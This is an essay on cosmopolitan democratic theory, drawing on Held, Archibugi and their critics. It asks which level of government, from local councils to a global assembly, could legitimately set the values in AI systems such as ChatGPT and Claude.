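# Cosmopolitan Democracy and AI Values: Which Level of Government Would Decide What

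## How AI values are set today and why the question crosses borders

Cosmopolitan democracy is the theory in political philosophy that democratic institutions should exist at every level from the local to the global, alongside states, so that people have a say in decisions that affect them across borders. David Held and Daniele Archibugi, its chief authors, developed it from the early 1990s. Since then, a handful of companies have built artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people in most countries use. These companies choose what the systems refuse to do and how they handle moral disputes, and "AI values" is shorthand for such choices. Because the theory predates these systems, its implications for AI values are largely a matter of inference.

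Suppose three people, in the Netherlands, Nigeria and Brazil, each ask ChatGPT whether a doctor may help a dying patient end their life. Dutch law allows this under conditions, while Nigerian and Brazilian law forbid it. The replies will differ in language and wording but will probably take the same approach, because OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, writes one set of rules for how its models should treat controversial subjects. OpenAI changed those rules in February 2025. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, ChatGPT had tended either to refuse delicate topics or to take a fairly mainstream view, and OpenAI now wanted it to engage with them, emphasizing neutrality and multiple perspectives. Someone who asked before and after the change could have received a refusal the first time and a survey of opinions the second, although neither the law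 nor public opinion had changed in any of the three countries.

Neutrality does not solve OpenAI's problem, because a Brazilian who regards the practice as killing and a Dutch patient who regards it as a right may both object to having their view presented as one among several. TechRadar thought OpenAI was unlikely to please everyone whatever it did, which seems right, but someone still has to choose a rule.

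### From the document to the conversation

A developer (the company or other body that trains an AI model and sets its initial behaviour) usually begins with a behaviour document, a written statement of how the model should act. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how OpenAI drafts its behaviour document, the Model Spec. Any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from across the company's departments approves the final version. OpenAI also gathers public feedback and reports that it has made many changes in response.

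OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision on 18 August 2026 that covered, among other things, how models should relate to teenagers. Another followed ten weeks later, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced as a reorganisation around underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version close to the old one in philosophy and in practice, but the company could have made larger changes through the same internal procedure.

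Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, calls its equivalent a constitution. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company says in summary that it wants Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the ...". *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes an 84-page text, written primarily for Claude itself, in which Anthropic tries to instil its chosen values by giving the reasons for them. OpenAI, by contrast, writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers. Anthropic may also supplement the constitution with narrower guidelines, for instance on medical advice or cybersecurity, as long as they do not conflict with it.

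A document changes nothing until the developer trains a model on it. Training adjusts the model over a very large number of examples and corrections until its answers come close to what the developer intends. Outsiders take part only if the developer invites them. Training does not work perfectly. OpenAI writes the Model Spec for behaviour up to about three months ahead of what its models currently do, and it gives several reasons why they fall short. Training may lag behind a revision or teach something the company did not want, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. A parliament or assembly that won the right to write part of the document would therefore still depend on the developer's engineers to make the model follow it.

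Next, the business that builds a product on the model, such as a bank, school or clinic, adds its own instructions. (OpenAI confusingly calls these customers "developers"; Anthropic calls them "operators".) OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the October 2025 Model Spec that users often cannot see these instructions and may not know they exist. It still gave these customers broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. OpenAI can also add hidden settings, for example to apply different rules to younger users.

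Users are the last to instruct the model, and it should normally comply when they ask for a shorter answer, a blunter tone, or the case for one side only. It should refuse a request for help making a bomb, because behaviour documents rank the sources of instruction and give the developer's firmest rules the highest authority.

OpenAI defends this arrangement on the grounds that it leaves most decisions to other people. The fixed rules are few and mostly prohibitions. Nearly everything else is a default, meaning what an AI system does when no user, customer or public body has told it otherwise. OpenAI argues that if it instead trained its models to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This is a fair point, since a developer that built its opinions in as fixed rules would hold more power over its users.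 But a default still applies in every conversation where nobody changes it, and OpenAI decides which rules are defaults.

It also determines how far a country's customs count. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI could adapt ChatGPT to a locality only at the lowest tier of guidance, which covered matters such as tone and style, unless the law required more. A government could therefore require larger changes by passing a law, but a widely shared custom was not enough. Newsroom America reported that the October 2026 revision added a default on following relevant social norms. Someone must still decide which society's norms are relevant when a user in Jakarta talks to a model from San Francisco.

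### Which questions are value questions

Much of what goes into a model doesn't need to be decided democratically. How much paracetamol damages the liver is a factual question, and the answer should be the same in Lima as in Oslo. Whether a model calculates more reliably when it writes out its working is an engineering question. OpenAI once advised models to do this in its Model Spec, but later models learned to do it in training without the advice.

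A value question is a question about how an AI system should behave that facts alone cannot settle. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. It says that a more intelligent model can often do without detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but that intelligence does not show which trade-offs to make in ethics. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to help with the plan, and it treats a reply that dwells on the need to justify the business ethically as a violation. Facts can settle how many people smoking kills but not whether an assistant should mention it unasked, and a health ministry might well prefer the reply that OpenAI rejects.

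Other questions mix fact and value judgement. Psychologists can study how treating a chatbot as a close friend affects a fifteen-year-old. Research cannot establish how much risk is worth accepting for the sake of a young person's freedom, or whether that judgement belongs to the parents, and societies differ a good deal on both. Requests for hazardous information are also mixed. How much an answer would help someone build a weapon is a technical question, but how many honest researchers a model should turn away to stop one attacker is a value judgement. Mixed cases are probably the most common, and they complicate any plan to hand AI values to experts, whose expertise covers only part of the question.

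### Users in most countries, developers in a few

About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), up from a little over 900 million in February 2026. The actual number of people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI acknowledges it may count a person with several accounts or devices more than once.

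Nearly 90% of these users were outside the United States and Canada when the weekly total was nearly 900 million, according to an estimate by the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower reported in Muppidi's *OpenAI’s International Conundrum*. If that share has held, roughly a billion of the accounts in the December figure belong to people outside those two countries. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* lists India, Brazil, Japan and France among the largest markets. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, among adults on individual plans, more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. In relative terms, use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia.

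Claude is also widely used outside the United States. Anthropic reports that the country accounted for 21.6% of the use of Claude.ai, the consumer version, in 2025. India came second, with 5.8% of almost a million conversations that Anthropic sampled that November. These are shares of use, not of users, so they can't be compared directly with the ChatGPT figures.

The leading AI developers are based in very few places. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives an address in San Francisco. OpenAI has its headquarters in the same city, and Google and Meta are a short drive to the south. Most of the other leading developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known exception.

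### The problem of legitimacy

Legitimacy is a body's right to make decisions for others, as distinct from its power to do so. The developers have the power. But users did not elect the people who approve the Model Spec and cannot remove them. Claude's users cannot remove Anthropic's directors either, most of whom a trust will choose. Because Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, its directors must balance stockholders' interests against those of people "materially affected" by its conduct and against a stated public purpose, but the law does not give those people a vote.

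Americans are in a somewhat better position than people elsewhere, such as the Nigerian user in the example, because they can vote for legislators who have authority over these companies at home. Her own government has real power to regulate or block the service inside Nigeria, but that does not give her a part in writing the rules that OpenAI applies everywhere.

A user who objects to OpenAI's rules can switch to a competitor. OpenAI also publishes the rules, in a document called the Model Spec, so that anyone can criticise them, and describes the document as a tool of transparency and accountability. Accountability means that a power-holder must answer to others, who can judge its conduct against a standard and impose a penalty. Publication supplies the standard, but the penalty is harder to identify. By Faisal's figures, only about one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays, so most have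 no subscription to cancel. Advertising may make the imbalance worse, because a company loses less revenue when a user in a poor country leaves. The Decoder cites the image-sharing site Pinterest, which earns an average of $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents per user elsewhere. OpenAI's figures may differ, but if they are similar, users have the least power to penalise the company by leaving in the places where ChatGPT is growing fastest. Some people affected by a model never chose to use it, such as job applicants whose applications an employer sorts with its help, so they cannot switch to another.

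Many democratic theorists would start instead from the all-affected principle, which holds that those significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) reason similarly that because the arrival of AI affects everyone, its development and deployment should arguably be under democratic control. They add that what to govern democratically, who should have a say and how all depend on why one values democracy.

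The all-affected principle, that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, points towards a worldwide public for a default that reaches a billion people. Subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to handle it adequately, often points towards a smaller one. A school, for example, can decide how its tutoring program addresses pupils without consulting people in other countries. Most of the choices that developers now make for everyone fall between that case and a worldwide rule on assisted dying. People who accept both principles can still disagree about what counts as "significantly" affected or "adequately" handled, and therefore about who should make each choice and at what level.

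## Held's model: public law and assemblies from city to world

David Held, a British political theorist, accepted both the all-affected principle and subsidiarity, and he thought they belonged together. He started from the old democratic idea that people should govern themselves and ended up proposing a global parliament. Many readers who accept that idea will resist the proposal.

### Self-government when power crosses borders

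Held (1995), in *Democracy and the Global Order*, based his argument on the principle of autonomy. People should have equal rights, and therefore equal obligations, in deciding on the political framework that creates and limits their opportunities. They should be "free and equal" in settling the conditions they live under, provided that they do not use the framework to take away the rights of others. The principle guarantees a share in the decision rather than a particular result, so a citizen who votes on a tax and loses has still had her share. Lupel (2005), in *Tasks of a Global Civil Society*, explains that Held saw the self that governs itself as part of a community, so by autonomy he did not mean the freedom of isolated individuals to pursue their own interests.

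David Goldblatt, reviewing the book for the New Left Review, described its method as an immanent critique, which criticizes a view from its own premises. Liberal democrats already believe in personal autonomy, impersonal law and individual rights. Held argued that these beliefs commit them to a far more demanding kind of democracy than periodic elections to a national parliament, and to restraining power outside government as well. If a single employer can close off most of the opportunities in a town, restraining only public officials leaves a good deal of power unchecked. Goldblatt thought this critique potentially ferocious, and noted that Held defended political intervention in the economy on democratic grounds rather than the more familiar egalitarian ones.

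Goldblatt was a sympathetic reader who had worked with Held on a research project about globalisation, but he pointed out that the principle of autonomy has a limited scope. It provides no standard for judging between rival visions of the good life or settling moral differences. Applied to AI values, the principle could support a claim by Dutch, Nigerian and Brazilian users to a say in how ChatGPT discusses assisted dying, but they could not use it to decide what ChatGPT ought to say.

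Held (1997) argued in *Democracy and Globalization* that states control less than democratic theory assumes, which limits people's ability to govern themselves through them. Currency dealers traded more than a trillion dollars a day, about fifty-five times the value of real trade, and this made it harder for a government to choose its own monetary policy. Multinational companies accounted for 70% of world trade. They could move work to countries with cheaper labour, and this possibility influenced governments whether or not a company ever left. Even a Coca-Cola bottling plant in Zimbabwe, small by world standards, had a major influence on local management practices and some influence on economic policy.

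Held called the result "overlapping communities of fate". A community of fate is a group of people whose prospects depend on the same decisions and events. Supporters of democracy had usually taken the nation to be such a community. Held thought that people now belong to several at once, of different sizes, many of which do not match any country's borders. One of his examples was BSE, or mad cow disease. When meat from infected cattle in one country is sold in another, people in both countries are at risk, but only voters in the first can remove the responsible minister.

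The extent of this process is disputed. Goldblatt observed that most human activity still takes place on a small spatial scale, that national economies have proved surprisingly resilient, and that some forms of international activity may have been greater around 1900. Held, by contrast, cited figures showing that exports and imports were around 12–13% of the output of advanced industrial countries in the gold standard era, before 1914, and 15–20% or more from the late 1970s. But he rejected the claim that the nation-state was finished. His argument doesn't depend on that claim, because even one decision with serious effects abroad leaves people living with a result they had no vote on. The number of such decisions does, however, affect how many new institutions the world needs.

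Held concluded that democracy needs more levels. Elections give a government authority because the voters are roughly the people its decisions affect. Where that stops being true, elections within each state can no longer fully provide that authority.

Held (2003), in *Cosmopolitanism*, gave several reasons for thinking that negotiation between elected governments, an obvious alternative, is inadequate. Separate national authorities are poorly matched to problems that cross borders. Each state is tempted to leave the burden of a common solution to the others. Leading states and vested interests tend to dominate the negotiations, and many of those with a stake in the outcome, including some states, have too little voice. Held also complained that existing diplomacy resembled a club, run by the executive branches of governments and usually in secret. These are good reasons to change how governments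 negotiate. It is harder to say whether they also justify new parliaments, since a more open and equal system of treaties might meet some of the same complaints.

### The four principles and their justification

In the same work, Held set out the moral basis of the theory in four principles:

- *Egalitarian individualism.* The ultimate units of moral concern are individual people, each of equal worth. States and other communities matter for what they do for people.
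- *Reciprocal recognition.* Everyone must acknowledge this equal worth in everyone else, so a person cannot claim it for herself and deny it to foreigners.
- *Consent.* People need a political process free of coercion through which to negotiate their differences and common projects, and it must take account of each person's equal status.
- *Inclusiveness and subsidiarity.* This joins the all-affected principle to subsidiarity. Held specified that those significantly affected should, other things being equal, have an equal opportunity to influence a decision, directly or through elected representatives.

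The fourth principle shapes most of Held's institutional design, and it can favour either local or larger bodies. Decentralising a decision usually increases each person's influence over it. But if a decision affects people in forty countries, a local body excludes most of them, and including them requires a larger one. Held therefore thought that the same concern for participation could justify a village council in one case and a global assembly in another. He also proposed tests for when an issue should move to a higher level. By "significantly" he meant only "non-trivially", a low threshold. Raising it would result in far fewer global decisions.

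Held thought these principles needed justification, and he supported them with two "metaprinciples", his term for general ideas about how to justify principles.

The metaprinciple of autonomy is historical. Held found an understanding of the citizen as a free and equal person in the public culture of democratic and democratizing societies. He claimed to work out what this understanding implies without relying on any theory of human nature or religious truth.

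The metaprinciple of impartialist reasoning is philosophical. People should test a proposed rule by considering it from others' points of view and asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. "It serves my country" is not a sufficient reason. Suppose a developer's home government wanted chatbots everywhere to present its foreign policy favourably. Officials in Washington or Beijing could explain why this suited them, but they would struggle to find a reason that a Brazilian should accept. Held presented the method as a way to discard bad principles in a discussion that stays open to new challenges. He did not think it could prove that one set of principles was uniquely correct.

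According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy*, postcolonial writers object that Held's model copies liberal institutions of European and American origin onto a global scale. Held replied that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is valid. He argued that if other cultures come to share the language of autonomy, they do so because it protects equal status, which other political languages have ignored or suppressed. This reply should satisfy someone who values equal status and distrusts only the origin of the vocabulary, but it should be less convincing to someone who ranks religious duty or social harmony above individual autonomy. Lupel adds that such people are also found in Western countries, and that Held himself thought the traditions of Rousseau and Marx, along with conservative Jewish and Christian ones, had no core commitment to autonomy.

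### Seven sites of power and the law that binds them

In the 1995 book, Held looked for the obstacles to equal self-government in seven "sites of power", settings in which power shapes what people can do, including their ability to take part in public decisions. Government is only one of the seven, and Held attached a cluster of rights to each.

| Site of power | What power there can shape | Matching cluster of rights |
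|---|---|---|
| The body | Health and physical safety | Health rights, such as physical and emotional well-being and control over fertility |
| Welfare | The skills and support people need to take part in their community | Social rights, such as universal education and childcare |
| Culture | Belief, identity and expression | Cultural rights, such as freedom of thought and expression, and toleration |
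| Civic associations | The groups people form outside the state | Civic rights, such as freedom to form associations and to receive information |
| The economy | Work, income and ownership | Economic rights, such as a minimum income and access to productive resources |
| Organised violence and coercion | War, policing and threats of force | Pacific rights, such as peaceful coexistence and a lawful foreign policy |
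| Legal and regulatory institutions | How rules are made and applied | Political rights, such as a fair chance to take part in debate and elections |

Held coined the word "nautonomy" for the condition that these rights should prevent, in which life chances are so unequal that they limit or erode people's ability to participate in politics. It can exist even where an election monitor would find nothing wrong. For example, a woman who never learned to read because her village had no school for girls can vote freely, but she cannot read the proposals or write to an official. She suffers from nautonomy at the site of welfare. A well-educated woman who stays silent at a public meeting because her employer would dismiss her for speaking suffers from it at the site of the economy.

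Inequality counts as nautonomy only when it gives some people a much better chance than others of shaping the rules they all live under. Held could accept that a surgeon earns more than a porter, provided the difference does not have this effect. The theory can therefore support intervention in the economy without demanding equal incomes. But wealth nearly always brings some political advantage, so anyone applying the theory has to judge how much is too much.

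The seven clusters of rights form the content of cosmopolitan democratic law, Held's term for a public law that binds every holder of power, within states and across them. Each right implies a duty for whoever holds power at the relevant site, such as a ministry, an army or a company. Held wanted parliaments and courts at every level to adopt the same basic rights, so that a person could rely on them at home and abroad.

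Treaties, unlike cosmopolitan democratic law, are agreements between states. A state that does not sign is usually not bound, and many treaties allow a state to leave. A treaty normally affects companies and individuals only after a government has turned its promises into national law. Suppose that sixty governments signed a treaty on how chatbots should treat children. A developer based in a country that had not signed would have no duty under the treaty itself, though it might have to obey the laws of the signatories where it did business. Under cosmopolitan democratic law, the developer would have the duty directly, and a child's parents could rely on it without waiting for their government to take up the case.

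Held saw the beginnings of a law above states in agreements that states had already made. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gave people equal rights wherever they were born, and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court outlawed genocide and crimes against humanity. He conceded that these principles had little effect on most political and economic policy. His best evidence for such a law also still came from agreements that depended on states' consent.

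### Why an AI developer would fall under this law

Held devised the seven sites long before systems such as ChatGPT existed, so applying them to AI developers is an inference from his scheme. A widely used system seems to touch all seven. It answers or refuses a teenager's question about contraception (the body) and tutors pupils (welfare). Employers use it to sort job applications (the economy), and campaigners use it to write leaflets (civic associations). Its rules on weapons affect who can threaten violence. A tenant may ask it whether she can challenge an eviction (the legal site), and the answer she gets may depend partly on how readily the developer lets it discuss the law.

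Culture may be the most important site, because one set of defaults governs how an AI system presents moral and political disputes to people in most countries. Held made a similar point in 1997 about multinational media companies, including Disney, Time Warner and Rupert Murdoch's group. He thought that national communities no longer determined by themselves the cultural life in which their citizens formed their values and judgements, though he did not think the companies were producing a single global culture. Unlike a film studio, a chatbot answers each person's question in private, so nobody else sees what it left out.

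A system can affect a site of power, however, without causing nautonomy there. Whether ChatGPT sounds cheerful or dry has no plausible effect on anyone's political standing. A default that led it to explain one party's tax plan fully and the other's in a sentence would be a stronger case of nautonomy, especially for users with few other sources in their language. The effect depends largely on how much people rely on the system, since a voter who also reads two newspapers can correct a one-sided answer fairly easily. On this reading, the law would apply to the developer as a holder of power, but it would constrain some of the developer's choices heavily and others hardly at all.

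Held's cultural rights include freedom of thought and expression, which would protect users from a censoring government as well as from a careless company. The law therefore would not necessarily give public bodies control over a model's output. It would more likely impose duties of fairness and openness. For example, a right to receive information might entitle users at least to know when a business has added hidden instructions to a chatbot. Legislators and courts would decide whether it does, and Held proposed several new legislatures and courts.

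### The assemblies, agencies and referendums

Held listed five institutional requirements in 2003. The most ambitious is a global assembly, either a reformed United Nations General Assembly or a new body alongside it. It would focus on problems such as disease, food supply, debt, global warming and weapons of mass destruction. It would mainly pass framework laws, which set standards and leave lower levels to work out the details. For AI, such a law might require every developer to protect children but let each region or country choose an age limit. The assembly could also start emergency action where lives were at immediate risk, and intervene directly if other levels of government were failing to protect people. Otherwise, as far as possible, the people most immediately affected should make decisions and carry them out.

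Held described the members of this assembly as "all democratic states and agencies". Taken literally, this would exclude China, where most of the leading AI developers outside the United States are based. Including China would strengthen the assembly's claim to speak for the world but weaken its claim to be democratic. Held wanted a global constitutional convention of governments, citizen groups and social movements to agree on the assembly's terms of reference, and he admitted that agreement would be difficult.

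The model also requires regional parliaments. Held wanted Latin America and Africa to create them and the European Union to strengthen the one it has, so that people would accept regional decisions as legitimate, independent sources of regulation. A regional parliament could therefore make rules without waiting for the global assembly, but it would have to respect the rights in cosmopolitan democratic law.

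Held also wanted to open international agencies to the public, including the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Elected supervisors, or councils representing the interests involved, might scrutinise each agency and help set its agenda, and the agency would answer to the regional and global assemblies. Where agencies were weak or did not exist, as in environmental and social policy, Held thought governments should create new ones with enforcement powers. An international AI agency would fit this part of the plan well, although Held did not propose one.

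In Held's model, cross-border referendums would deal with disputed priorities in carrying out the core principles. The voters might be a cross-section of the public, the groups that a policy significantly affects, or national legislators. Held left this choice open, though it could decide the result. Heavy chatbot users, for example, might well disagree with the general public about how cautious chatbots should be. He also confined referendums to questions of implementation, which suggests that a majority could not use one to abolish the rights themselves.

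Finally, the system needs some means of coercion. Held proposed an accountable international police and military force to defend cosmopolitan law as a last resort. Military force seems unlikely to be useful in a dispute over a chatbot's defaults, where courts and regulators would matter much more. They would need some power over a company whose staff and computers may all be in one country.

The 1995 book divides a similar plan into short-term and long-term aims. In the short term, Held wanted to give developing countries a larger voice in the UN Security Council and to add a second chamber to the UN. States would have to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and a new court would hear human rights cases. He also proposed stronger regional bodies, cross-border referendums and an international military force. In the economy, he called for experiments with democratic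 forms of organisation.

Held's long-term aims go much further. He wanted to entrench a charter of rights and obligations across the different domains of power and to create a global parliament with a limited ability to raise revenue. Public money would pay for elections and deliberative assemblies, to keep economic interests out of politics. States would transfer a growing share of their armed forces to regional and global bodies, with the eventual aim of ending war between states. Everyone would receive a basic income. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the model has led to a long-running campaign for a UN parliamentary assembly. Such an assembly is closer to Held's short-term aims than to his long-term ones.

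States would survive under Held's model. Lupel quotes Held's 1995 book as predicting that the sovereign nation-state would in time "wither away", but in 1997 Held denied that his model required any general reduction in state power. The two statements are compatible if states lose their claim to be the sole and final authority on their territory. They would still tax, police and run schools. Higher bodies could override them only in clearly defined areas where their actions had effects abroad, and where both effectiveness and legitimacy required a regional or global decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia accordingly treats cosmopolitan democracy as less than world government, which would put states under a central authority with its own coercive powers.

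Held expected disputes about which body should decide what, and according to Lupel, he proposed a "Boundary Court" to resolve them. He also expected more direct participation in towns and more representation in larger units, and he hoped that the wider structure would revive local politics. In *Cosmopolitan Democracy*, Archibugi and Held (2011) explained that they preferred to call the theory "cosmopolitan" rather than "global" because they wanted change at local, national and regional levels too.

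### Does the law decide too much in advance?

Critics worry that cosmopolitan democratic law settles in advance much of what democratic bodies exist to decide. Held's theory starts from people governing themselves, but they have not voted on its seven clusters of rights, which cover childcare, income, foreign policy and much else. Lupel finds it unclear how far a local community would be free to differ from the general structure, since every level must remain compatible with it.

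Held replied that nobody can specify the meaning of equal dignity or equal respect once and for all, because it depends on traditions and on continuing public discussion. Democratic bodies would therefore have a substantial role in interpreting the principles. He also argued, in Lupel's account, that communities which lack a common legal framework have less self-determination than they suppose, because outside forces already limit their choices.

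The reply is more convincing for some questions than for others. A right to physical and emotional well-being does not settle whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying with a patient. Dutch and Brazilian legislators could each argue from it in good faith and reach different rules. Contraception is a harder case because Held included control over fertility in his list of health rights. A national parliament that voted to make chatbots withhold information about contraception would probably be in breach of the law, however large its majority. People who share Held's view will see this as the purpose of having rights, but others may feel that the question was decided before they could argue about it, and inviting them to discuss the meaning of "fertility" would do little to change that. The strength of the reply also depends on who makes the final decision. If judges do, public discussion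 may influence the law without controlling it.

Lupel asks who could legitimately found such an order when many people would not freely choose it. He doubts that states, peoples or businesses have any immediate interest in making transnational power democratic. States want to keep their sovereignty, businesses dislike new regulation, and the public is often more nationalistic than elites. Founding the system without broad agreement would tend to require coercion, which Lupel warns could provoke a violent reaction.

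Held answered pessimists with a historical comparison. In the sixteenth century, Europe's religious wars made a secular state, separate from both ruler and church, look impossible, yet it became the normal form of government. The comparison shows that institutions can change more than contemporaries expect, but it is less helpful on consent. By Goldblatt's account, Held attributed the success of liberal democratic states partly to their ability to mobilise for large-scale war, and he can hardly have wanted cosmopolitan democracy to spread the same way. His peaceful alternative, the constitutional convention, depends on the willingness that Lupel thinks is missing.

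Held later asked less of global institutions. In *Moral Cosmopolitanism and Democratic Values*, he and Maffettone responded to the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, who argue that standards of legitimacy designed for states do not fit most global institutions, many of which claim no right to rule and have no means of coercion. Held and Maffettone largely accepted this. They distinguished democratic institutions, such as majority voting and political parties, from democratic values, such as political equality, accountability and public deliberation. A global body might reasonably do without the institutions and still have to uphold the values, for instance by being transparent and hearing the people its decisions affect. They added that even a human right to democracy would not be a right to democracy in every organization, since churches, universities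 and sports clubs have different purposes from states.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI would have to show that the people affected by its Model Spec could make themselves heard and hold the company to account, but it would not have to hold a worldwide election to approve the document. This standard is easier to meet than the one in the 1995 book, and less exact. A company could claim to meet it by running a public consultation, so someone outside the company would still have to judge whether the consultation had any effect.

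## Archibugi's model: five levels and no sovereign

Daniele Archibugi, an Italian political theorist who worked closely with Held, supported most of the same institutions, including a world parliament. They differed over sovereignty, the claim to supreme authority over a territory. Held wanted to reshape that claim and Archibugi wanted to abandon it. The difference matters mainly when two elected public bodies give an AI developer opposite orders.

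### The Mururoa tests

In *Cosmopolitan Democracy and its Critics*, Archibugi (2004) illustrated the gap Held had described between voters and the people affected with the nuclear tests that France carried out in the mid-1990s at Mururoa, an atoll in the South Pacific. France, a long-established democracy, decided on the tests through its normal procedures. The French public got any security or energy benefits, while communities in the South Pacific bore the environmental harm. Archibugi thought French voters would have reacted quite differently to tests near Paris.

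The case is a little more complicated than Archibugi suggested, because Mururoa is in French Polynesia, whose inhabitants are French citizens and vote in French elections. But they were a few hundred thousand people in a country of nearly sixty million, and New Zealanders and Cook Islanders had no vote. A larger electorate would have included the New Zealanders but might have left the Polynesians as outnumbered as before. Archibugi's partial answer was that democratic theorists have long tried to consider how much each person has at stake as well as how many people are on each side. He complained that international politics neglects this.

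Like Held, Archibugi thought that an issue often affects people in several countries but not the whole world. His examples included a lake bordered by five states, a religious community scattered over several continents, and workers in different countries who depend on the same multinational company. Governments set up joint organisations to handle some of these matters, but he shared Held's complaint that officials dominate them.

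### What democracy requires at each level

Archibugi distinguished five levels: local, state, interstate, regional and global. He wanted strong local government that could also work across borders. Towns on opposite sides of a border may share a river, but states are rarely eager to give powers to a joint body, so the towns often have to act outside their official remit.

Archibugi described democratic states as laboratories of cosmopolitan democracy. When they decide what rights to give refugees and immigrants, they already face the question of who belongs to the public. They also have duties abroad. Archibugi accepted most of the philosopher John Rawls's precepts for the foreign policy of a liberal state, but objected that Rawls left each state to set its own rules. He thought a democratic state should follow procedures it shares with other states.

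At the interstate level, governments meet in organisations such as the United Nations. These apply some democratic principles, including the formal equality of members, but majority voting works badly there. Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and by Archibugi's figures states with only 5% of the world's population could form a majority. If votes were weighted by population, China, India, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Russia could outvote everyone else. Many of the governments have also never won a free election. Archibugi still thought some reforms were clearly worth supporting, such as ending the veto in the Security Council and giving poorer states more influence in the International Monetary Fund, where voting power depends on money.

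Archibugi's main example of a regional body was the European Union, which has an elected parliament. He did not expect other regions to copy it. In the Great Lakes region of central Africa, where colonial borders cut across older loyalties to villages and ethnic groups, he suggested an organisation that would include representatives of local communities as well as states. It could help manage conflicts that the states had failed to contain, even if its institutions were much less sophisticated than Europe's.

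The global level covers the same territory as the UN but represents individuals directly. Archibugi recalled the protesters at the 2001 G8 summit in Genoa, who claimed to speak for six billion people. The heads of government could fairly reply, "We got elected, who elected you?" A world parliament would show how many of the protesters' demands had majority support. In *Cosmopolitan Democracy*, Archibugi and Held conceded that such a body would probably have little power for a long time, though it could debate world problems in public.

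Archibugi saw the relations between these levels as mainly functional rather than hierarchical. Each body has authority because of the task it performs, and a larger body does not outrank a smaller one. For example, a town council might decide how its library's chatbot greets visitors, while a regional parliament regulates the sale of chatbots across borders. This works well when the tasks are separate, but advice on contraception is a matter of health, education and trade in services at once.

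### Constitutionalism in place of sovereignty

When tasks overlap under a system of sovereignty, the sovereign decides. Archibugi thought this undemocratic, whether the sovereign was a tyrant or a whole people, because the sovereign does not have to justify its actions to others. He proposed replacing sovereignty with constitutionalism, both within states and between them. A constitution would give each body its powers, and courts would settle disputes about competence, meaning which body is entitled to decide. The courts would need an explicit constitutional mandate, a condition Archibugi took from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen. Without one, a court that ruled on other bodies' powers would be claiming an authority that nobody had given it.

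Archibugi did not want a world government to back these courts. He described the project as one of "voluntary and revocable alliances" between governments and the bodies above them, which would share the means of coercion and use them only under judicial control. He admitted this was visionary. It assumes that governments will often respect rules even when nobody can force them to.

Some evidence supports the assumption. Archibugi pointed out that institutions in democratic states regularly take disputes over their powers to court without resorting to violence. But those courts operate inside states that have police forces. *Cosmopolitan Democracy* adds the example of companies that settle cross-border disputes in special commercial tribunals. This example is only partly persuasive, because a company that wins there can often ask a national court to enforce the award. Archibugi and Held also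 thought that the International Court of Justice, once its jurisdiction was compulsory, would influence governments even if nobody enforced its judgments. That seems more likely for a government that cares about its reputation than for one that has already decided to accept the damage to it.

Archibugi accepted that the formal claim to sovereignty still helps protect weaker states against stronger ones, but he thought governments had used it more often to shield their abuse of their own citizens. He also doubted that it preserved as much independence as people supposed. Norway stayed out of the European Union and Finland joined, yet he judged Norway's autonomy to be at greater risk, because Finland can argue its case inside the institutions that make European decisions. The comparison is fair where Norway has to live with those decisions anyway, but staying out does preserve some freedom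 where Norway can ignore them.

### Who would have the last word?

Several theorists who share Archibugi's aims think that he cannot avoid a final authority, or that he should not want to. The philosopher Thomas Pogge stayed closest to him. In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, Pogge (1992) proposed a vertical dispersal of sovereignty. Authority and patriotic feeling would spread over nested political units, from the neighbourhood through the town, province and state to the world, and no unit would dominate as the state does now. An objection dating back to Thomas Hobbes is that peace requires one authority above all the others. Pogge replied that federal countries already divide power between levels without collapsing.

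Ulaş (2016), in *Doing things by halves*, finds this reply inadequate. Pogge defined sovereignty as "unsupervised and irrevocable" authority over some issue. In a confederation, members can take back the powers they have lent, so the confederation's authority is revocable. In a federation, a constitution secures each level's powers, but the federation as a whole is a state. If a world constitution permanently guaranteed the powers of every neighbourhood and region, Ulaş sees no reason to deny that the whole system would be sovereign.

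Ulaş says much the same of Held, who wrote of "cosmopolitan sovereignty" and placed local, national and regional authorities under one legal framework. States would consent to join, but their membership would then no longer be voluntary as long as the system worked properly. Since Held also wanted to move military power to higher levels, Ulaş concludes that he had designed a world state but declined to call it one. Held could answer that his global bodies would have narrow tasks and that states would keep most of theirs. But the same is true of many federal governments, and this division of tasks would do little to help a country that wanted to leave.

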